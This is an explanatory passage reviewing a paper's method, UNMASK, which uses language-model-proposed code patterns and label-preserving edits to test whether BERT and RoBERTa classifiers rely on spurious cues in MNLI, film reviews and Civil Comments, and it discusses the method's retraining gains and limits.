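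Ebert and colleagues also inserted the words that scored highest across toxic comments, one at a time, at random places in 10,000 harmless comments. This raised the probability of "toxic" by 41 percentage points on average, compared with 31 for words chosen for their statistical association with toxic comments and only 6 for a list of identity terms. The result is good evidence that the classifier is sensitive to the highest-scoring words, but not that the sensitivity is a fault, because some of the words may be insults, and adding an insult should make a comment look more toxic. To show a fault, an edit has to leave the correct label unchanged.

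### Suspicions written as small programs

The system in *UNMASK* (August 2026) makes edits of that kind, starting from a language model's guesses about the training texts.

1. GPT-4o reads small batches of training texts without their labels and proposes patterns that should be irrelevant to the task. It writes each one as a line of code that returns true or false for any text.
2. The system repairs faulty code and merges duplicates, then runs each test on 5,000 training texts. It keeps patterns that go with a label in one part of the sample and again in a part held back for checking.
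3. It looks at texts where the pattern points to the wrong label, and checks whether the classifier predicts that label more often than when the pattern is absent.
4. GPT-4o rewrites texts to remove the pattern while keeping the correct label. The code checks that the pattern has gone, and a second language model, Qwen3-32B, checks the label without being told what it should be.
5. The system compares the classifier's output on the original and edited texts.

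For each pair of texts, the change is

Δp = p(edited text) − p(original text)

where p is the probability of the label that the pattern points to. The system concludes that the classifier depends on the pattern if p falls by more than three percentage points on average and the fall is statistically significant at the 1% level.

Because the patterns are code, they can describe features that a heat-map can't show by colouring a word, such as one sentence being much longer than another. The researchers tried the system on MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs in which a classifier decides whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. GPT-4o made 625 proposals, which the system reduced to 172 distinct patterns and then to a final ten. A full run, including the edits, cost less than $10 in language-model fees.

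### What "never" shows about the data and the model

In MNLI, a second sentence that contains "never" or another negation word is more likely to be a contradiction. *UNMASK* reports an odds ratio of 2.86 for this association. (The paper's introduction gives the figure for "never" alone, but in the detailed results it belongs to a list of 21 negation words that includes "never".)

odds ratio = (odds of contradiction with such a word) / (odds of contradiction without one)

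About 32% of contradictions contain one of these words, compared with about 14% of other pairs. Among 1,000 contradictions and 2,000 other pairs, 316 contradictions and 280 others would contain such a word, while 684 contradictions and 1,720 others would not. The odds that a pair is a contradiction are then 1.13 with such a word and 0.40 without one. Their ratio is about 2.8, which matches the reported figure apart from rounding.

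The ratio doesn't show whether a classifier uses the word, because even a perfect classifier would predict "contradiction" more often for sentences with "never", since more of them are contradictions. Editing the sentences can show whether it does. Removing the negation words while preserving the contradiction lowered the probability of "contradiction" by 7.9 points on average, and the system confirmed the dependence in both BERT and RoBERTa.

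Another pattern shows more clearly that two models can learn different things from the same data. It requires a word like "there" or "is" in the first sentence and "no" or "none" in the second, and has an odds ratio of 5.39. Removing it lowered BERT's probability by 6.8 points on average, but the same edits had no detectable effect on RoBERTa (p = 0.91).

The system confirmed nine of the ten patterns on BERT and six on RoBERTa. The results were the same across three training runs of each model, but every run used the same edits, so this consistency doesn't show that the edits were sound.

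The one pattern that *UNMASK* rejected for both models had the highest odds ratio, 10.01. The pattern combines a word like "always" in the first sentence with one like "never" in the second. *UNMASK* takes the rejection as a sign that a strong correlation in the data need not affect the model. The evidence for this is thin, because only 27 edited pairs were usable. The average drop was 7.4 points, nearly as large as for the negation words, and the paper calculates that the test had only a 34% chance of detecting an effect of the size observed in one of the BERT runs. A larger sample might well have confirmed the pattern.

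### Checking the Spielberg review with edits

A developer can use the same test to check a suspicion from a heat-map. The invented word-weight classifier wrongly labelled "Even Spielberg and an Oscar cannot save this dull script" positive. Suppose a poor attribution method colours "Spielberg", "Oscar" and "Even" bright green, and the developer suspects all three. In the edits below, the made-up name "Lindqvist" and the word "orchestra" have no weight in the classifier, and "lifeless" has a weight of −1.4. The review is still negative after each edit.

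| Edit | Logit | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 0.73 |
| "Spielberg" becomes "Lindqvist" | −0.9 | 0.29 |
| "Even" removed | 1.0 | 0.73 |
| "Oscar" becomes "orchestra" | −0.3 | 0.43 |
| "dull" becomes "lifeless" | 1.2 | 0.77 |

The first edit flips the label, which confirms the suspicion about "Spielberg". Removing "Even" has no effect, so the edits also show that the map was wrong about that word.

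The classifier also depends on "Oscar", but the developers still have to decide whether that is a fault.

The last row shows how the test can miss a word that the classifier uses. "Dull" has the second-largest weight in the sentence, but replacing it with "lifeless" barely changes the probability because "lifeless" has almost the same effect. An edit can also show no effect if the sentence contains two cues and either is enough for the label. Occlusion has the same weakness.

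The developer should repeat the swap in other reviews and with other names, in case "Lindqvist" has an odd effect of its own. Before language models could make such edits, people made them by hand. *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* describes a system in which people revised documents so that a different label applied, changing only what was necessary. The Spielberg edit instead changes the suspected cue and keeps the label.

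### Why the system found nothing in sentiment classifiers

The researchers also tried the system on two collections of film reviews. It found ten patterns in each that were strongly associated with a label, and had enough texts to test five in the first and eight in the second. The edits confirmed none of the patterns tested. The average change in probability was 0.3 points in the first collection and 0.7 in the second.

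*UNMASK* presents this as the right result. The patterns were lists of words like "terrible" and "excellent", which express the sentiment the classifier is supposed to detect. The test shows that BERT didn't need those particular words, not that it ignored them. An edit that removes "terrible" but keeps the review equally negative has to express the complaint in another way, just as "lifeless" replaced "dull".

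It also doesn't show that the classifiers had no spurious cues. None of the ten patterns from the shorter film reviews was a name, although the neighbourhood study had found that 92% of the sentences with "Spielberg" in the same collection were positive. Names may have been missed because each one is rare. A name that occurs in one text in a thousand appears about five times in a sample of 5,000, and only once or twice in the 30% held back for checking. This system can therefore easily miss rare cues, which people also need thousands of maps to find.

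### Edits that change too much or too little

A graduate-level reviewer read 100 of the edits that the system had accepted. The label was still correct in 94, and the pattern was gone in 98. Most of the label errors were subtle, such as changing "never" to "rarely", which softens a contradiction. This is a good result, but it comes from one reader. Qwen3-32B, the model used to accept or reject edits, matched the majority human label only 80.3% of the time on a harder set of sentence pairs, chosen because people disagreed about them.

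The code can also accept an edit that replaces a pattern with an equivalent missing from its list. In the paper's example, the second sentence of a pair denies that temples in Nepal may take the pagoda form "because no one knows this construction style". GPT-4o rewrote it to say they "cannot" use the form because the style is "unknown". The code counted the negation as removed because its list contains "can't" but not "cannot". If a classifier treats "cannot" like "no", the measured effect of removing negation will be too small.

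That edit removed four patterns at once, as the system normally does when a text contains several. *UNMASK* acknowledges that Δp therefore measures the effect of the whole edit and may overstate the contribution of any single pattern, and that no rewrite can keep everything else in a text the same.

The system can only find cues that GPT-4o proposes and can express as a true-or-false test. *UNMASK* lists topic, style and meaning among the things it cannot detect. Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Shortcut Maze*, treat style and concept cues as separate categories from word occurrence, so the gap is substantial. The choice of language model seems to matter less. When the open model gpt-oss-120b proposed the MNLI patterns, its candidates included nine of the ten that GPT-4o had found, and the two final lists had about eight in common. The researchers did not repeat the edits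 with this model.

### What retraining gained

A confirmed pattern is most useful if it leads to a better classifier. The researchers tested their MNLI classifiers on HANS, a set of sentence pairs in which many second sentences reuse words from the first without following from it. BERT scored 52.4%, barely above the 50% expected from guessing. They then used a small helper model, trained only on the patterns, to reduce how much BERT gained by learning them too. The best version of this method raised BERT's score by 12.58 points, to 65.0%, and lowered accuracy on ordinary MNLI pairs by no more than 1.2 points. RoBERTa's score rose 4.1 points from 74.5%.

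BERT still misclassified most pairs in which the second sentence repeated a run of words from the first but didn't follow from it, though its accuracy on them rose from 1.4% to 19.3%.

For toxic comments, the researchers divided the Civil Comments test set into 16 groups by label and by which of eight identities the comments mentioned. They then measured worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy in the group where the classifier did worst. Retraining only the final layer, on texts in which each pattern was equally common under both labels, raised worst-group accuracy from 59.0% to 71.8% for BERT and from 55.7% to 72.1% for RoBERTa. An earlier study reached 70.1% with the same kind of retraining, but needed people to label the identities in the comments. *UNMASK* matched that without such labels, although BERT's overall accuracy fell from 92.6% to 91.0%.

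Much simpler ways of finding cues also helped. BERT's worst-group accuracy averaged 64.8% when the cues were the ten words most strongly associated with a label, and 68.2% when such words were filtered with the system's statistics. On HANS, the plain version of the helper method reached 63.8% with the system's patterns and 60.5% with single words. The 60.5% result came from only one training run, and the 63.8% result varied by about four points between runs.

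The order was reversed with the helper method on Civil Comments, where single words gave a worst-group accuracy of 69.3% and the system's patterns gave 66.0%. For each of the eight identities, the patterns made BERT more accurate on harmless comments but less accurate on toxic ones, compared with the average of the simpler methods. Kennedy and colleagues faced a similar choice between raising fewer false alarms and missing fewer attacks.

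The evidence that the edits themselves improve retraining is even weaker. On Civil Comments, a stricter version that removed one pattern at a time failed to confirm one of the ten patterns for BERT. Leaving that pattern out raised worst-group accuracy by 1.2 points, less than the variation between runs. Retraining on the eight unconfirmed sentiment patterns barely changed accuracy on similar reviews, so skipping the edits did little harm there. The edits are mainly useful to a developer for showing which suspicions are true of a particular model.

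### An insult on the list of spurious cues

The instructions asked GPT-4o for patterns that were not essential to the task, which also left the choice of what counted as irrelevant to GPT-4o. For Civil Comments, most of the ten patterns concerned race, religion or sexual orientation, similar to the identity terms that people had previously listed by hand. But the pattern with the largest effect was a list of derogatory words such as "idiot" and "stupid". Removing them lowered BERT's predicted probability of "toxic" by 66.8 percentage points.

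The system classified "idiot" as a confirmed spurious cue, but an insult is ordinary evidence that a comment is toxic. Like "terrible" in a film review, the word expresses what the classifier is meant to detect. The size of the drop may still reveal a weakness. If the edited comments remained abusive, BERT relied too much on the insult and would probably miss abuse in politer language. But retraining the filter to treat "idiot" as irrelevant would be the wrong fix. Someone who knows what the filter is for still has to read the final list and decide which patterns to remove.
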